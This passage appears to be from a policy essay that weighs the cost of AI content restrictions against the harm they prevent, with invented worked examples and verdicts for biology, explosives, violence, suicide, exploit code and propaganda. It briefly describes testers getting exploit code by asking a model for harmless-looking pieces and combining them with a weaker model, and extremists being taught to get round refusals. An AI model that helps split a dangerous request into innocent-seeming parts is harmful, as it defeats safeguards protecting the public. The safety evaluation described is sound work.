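Δp is how much the restriction reduces the probability of the harm in a year, and H is the size of the harm. N is the number of legitimate requests the restriction blocks that year, and c is the average cost of a block. Both sides have to be in the same unit, so the examples below use dollars and value a life at $10 million, somewhat less than American regulators do. The other figures are invented.

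| | Catastrophic harm | Limited harm |
|---|---|---|
| What might happen | An epidemic that kills 100,000 people | An attack that kills three people |
| Size of the harm (H) | $1 trillion | $30 million |
| Fall in yearly probability (Δp) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| **Expected yearly benefit** | **$100 million** | **$3 million** |
| Legitimate requests blocked (N) | 50 million | 50 million |
| Cost of each block (c) | $1 | $1 |
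| **Yearly cost** | **$50 million** | **$50 million** |

The restriction on help that could lead to a catastrophe is worth having, even though it prevents only one epidemic every 10,000 years on average. The other restriction prevents an attack every ten years, but its drawbacks far outweigh that benefit.

The second restriction could be worthwhile if it were narrower. If the model refused only when a user had expressed a wish to hurt someone, it would catch fewer plotters, perhaps half as many, but might block only 100,000 legitimate requests. The benefit would then be $1.5 million and the cost $100,000. For limited harms, a safeguard's precision in picking out dangerous requests can therefore matter more than how many of them it stops.

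The fall in probability, Δp, is by far the least certain input. A company can count blocked requests in its logs, and it could ask a sample of users what they lost from each one. Past epidemics and attacks give a rough idea of how large the harm might be. But estimating Δp requires knowing how many people want to cause the harm, how many of them lack only what the model would have told them, and how many of those would not find it elsewhere.

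In the catastrophic example, the restriction breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability by 1 in 20,000. The specialists surveyed by Williams, Righetti and colleagues thought certain AI abilities would raise the probability of such an epidemic by 1.2 percentage points a year. If they were right, a restriction would have to remove only 0.4% of the added risk to break even, compared with about 42% if they overestimated the danger a hundredfold. Removing 42% is a lot to expect of a safeguard that people can avoid by switching models. An error that large is possible, since the estimate concerns an event with almost no precedent, and virologists were badly wrong about how many novices would succeed in the laboratory trial.

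Some blocks also do far more harm than others. A student who has to open a textbook loses a few minutes. But if the restriction delayed by one day a medicine that would save 10,000 lives a year, about 27 more people would die. By the same valuation, that is a loss of $270 million, which is more than the restriction's entire benefit in the example. This is the best argument for access by application, because exempting a few thousand laboratories barely changes the number of blocks but removes the most harmful ones.

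Vetting can miss a dangerous insider, as the anthrax letters suggest. A company can reduce this risk by keeping records of what approved users do. Vetting also tends to favour people at well-known institutions over independent researchers and those in poorer countries, and a company can fix this only by spending time and money on applicants who are harder to verify.

### Verdicts by type of content

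These verdicts come from applying the rule to the evidence on crime, terrorism, suicide and computer security, and to the biology trials. The second column shows how well the evidence supports the claim that restricting the content would reduce harm.

| Content | Strength of evidence | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting for mass-casualty biology | Moderate for work at a computer, inconclusive for laboratory work | Refusal for the public, access by application for biologists | The possible harm is so large that a small reduction in risk is enough |
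| Explosives instructions | Weak to moderate | Refusal of designs and troubleshooting, with monitoring | Some bombers got stuck on problems that good advice could solve, and few other people need the details |
| Planning of ordinary violence | Weak | Monitoring, with refusal when someone reveals an intention to hurt people | Most such attacks need no special knowledge, and most of the questions have innocent uses |
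| Suicide methods | Strong for news coverage, indirect for chatbots | Refusal of details, with an offer of help | Publicity about methods has been followed by additional deaths |
| Working attack code | Moderate | Access by application, with monitoring | Anyone can run copied code, but defenders need it for testing |
| Extremist persuasion | Weak | Refusal to produce propaganda, with no restriction on studying it | Propaganda mostly strengthens existing beliefs, but few legitimate users need a model to write more of it |
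| General science, history and news | Almost none | No restriction | Enormous numbers of people use it, and it is available everywhere |

The conclusion that biology answers should be restricted depends more on how severe the harm could be than on proof that a chatbot can get a beginner through laboratory work. It should change if larger trials with current models again find little benefit. The restriction should cover little beyond what a weapons project would need. Anthropic's August revision allowed ordinary questions about symptoms and test results, and nothing in the trials or the historical cases suggests that blocking them had made anyone safer.

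The reason to refuse help with explosives is that a chatbot can solve a particular person's problem, as a video did for Anders Breivik. Such help would be more useful to a bomber than another copy of a manual. A general account of how explosives work, or of how investigators traced a past attack, doesn't solve such problems, and refusing to give one would mainly affect students and crime reporters.

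Ordinary violence is hard to prevent by refusing questions because people planning it can ask the same questions as everyone else. Someone planning to drive into a crowd might ask when a parade starts, and so might anyone who wants to watch it. An AI system can't tell them apart unless the rest of the conversation reveals the difference. Monitoring is more promising because it can cover a series of conversations, but the Tumbler Ridge case shows that it achieves little unless someone acts on the findings.

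The evidence on suicide is the strongest, but it concerns newspapers and a best-selling book. News coverage reaches people who were not looking for a method, unlike a chatbot user who asks for one. The case for withholding details of methods is still fairly secure because doing so has few drawbacks. Doctors and researchers who need the information can get it from medical literature, and the model can decline to describe a method while continuing to talk to the person.

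Attack code becomes less dangerous as people install patches, so restrictions on it can be temporary. They are also difficult to enforce. According to Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, outside testers spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get working exploits from the model, and never got a complete one from it alone. In four sessions they succeeded with the help of a weaker model, after asking Fable for harmless-looking pieces without revealing the purpose. Anthropic expects weaker models could have done about as well on their own, in which case Fable's answers added little.

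Refusing to write propaganda has few downsides, but there is little evidence that it prevents violence. Germany's law on illegal posts apparently reduced hate crimes only slightly. Such limited evidence supports a narrow refusal. In Anthropic's tests, for example, the model helped with ordinary messaging for a social media campaign but would not produce the posting schedule and account histories that would have made the campaign's accounts look like independent people. Someone who asks why a movement attracts followers should get a full answer.

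Restricting general knowledge puts a tiny burden on each user that adds up to a large total, and it barely lowers the probability of an attack because the same facts are in every library. Some facts about chemistry or history will occasionally help an attacker, as a Reader's Digest article helped one in Kansas, but roads and telephones also occasionally help attackers.

### Catastrophe and ordinary terrorism

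Terrorism researchers complain that AI companies concentrate on hypothetical disasters and pay too little attention to the kinds of attacks that already happen. Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026), in *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors*, see a pressing need for safety work that reflects how extremists actually use AI. Antonia Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, argues that Boko Haram already uses AI in its fighting and daily operations, and that this is only the start.

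Anthropic's published tests give the complaint some support. The formal risk thresholds in the Fable 5.1 card cover biological and chemical weapons, hacking, manipulation and the automation of AI research, but not shootings or homemade bombs. Without a system prompt, the model did worse than its predecessor in long conversations about violent extremism. Anthropic reports that the app's instructions and other safeguards made up for much of this. The model also did worse on biological weapons, but Anthropic had a dedicated classifier as an additional safeguard in that area.

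The companies reply that one catastrophe could kill more people than decades of ordinary attacks. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that government AI institutes now also treat a major AI-enabled attack as a credible concern. It ends with nine predictions about how the first such attack might happen. Unlike most warnings about terrorism, they are written so that events can prove them wrong.

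Severity is less decisive than the reply suggests. The specialists' estimate of added epidemic risk amounts to 1,200 expected deaths a year. Terrorists killed about 7,500 people worldwide in 2024, according to the Global Terrorism Index, so if AI made terrorism 10% deadlier, it would add about 750 deaths a year. The two figures are similar, and both are guesses. An epidemic could also kill far more than 100,000 people, which is a reason to give epidemic risk more weight than the expected deaths suggest.

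Refusals are also better suited to preventing biological attacks than ordinary terrorism. The requests that matter for a biological weapon are unusual, and a company can block them without affecting most of its users. Boko Haram's reported questions about captured equipment, tactics and motorcycles resemble those of soldiers, historians and mechanics, and its trainers taught people how to get round refusals. The severity of biological attacks is therefore a good reason to reserve the broadest and most expensive safeguards for biology, but not to neglect monitoring for ordinary terrorism. If a group uses several accounts to ask about the same war week after week, a company can investigate that pattern without refusing anyone else.
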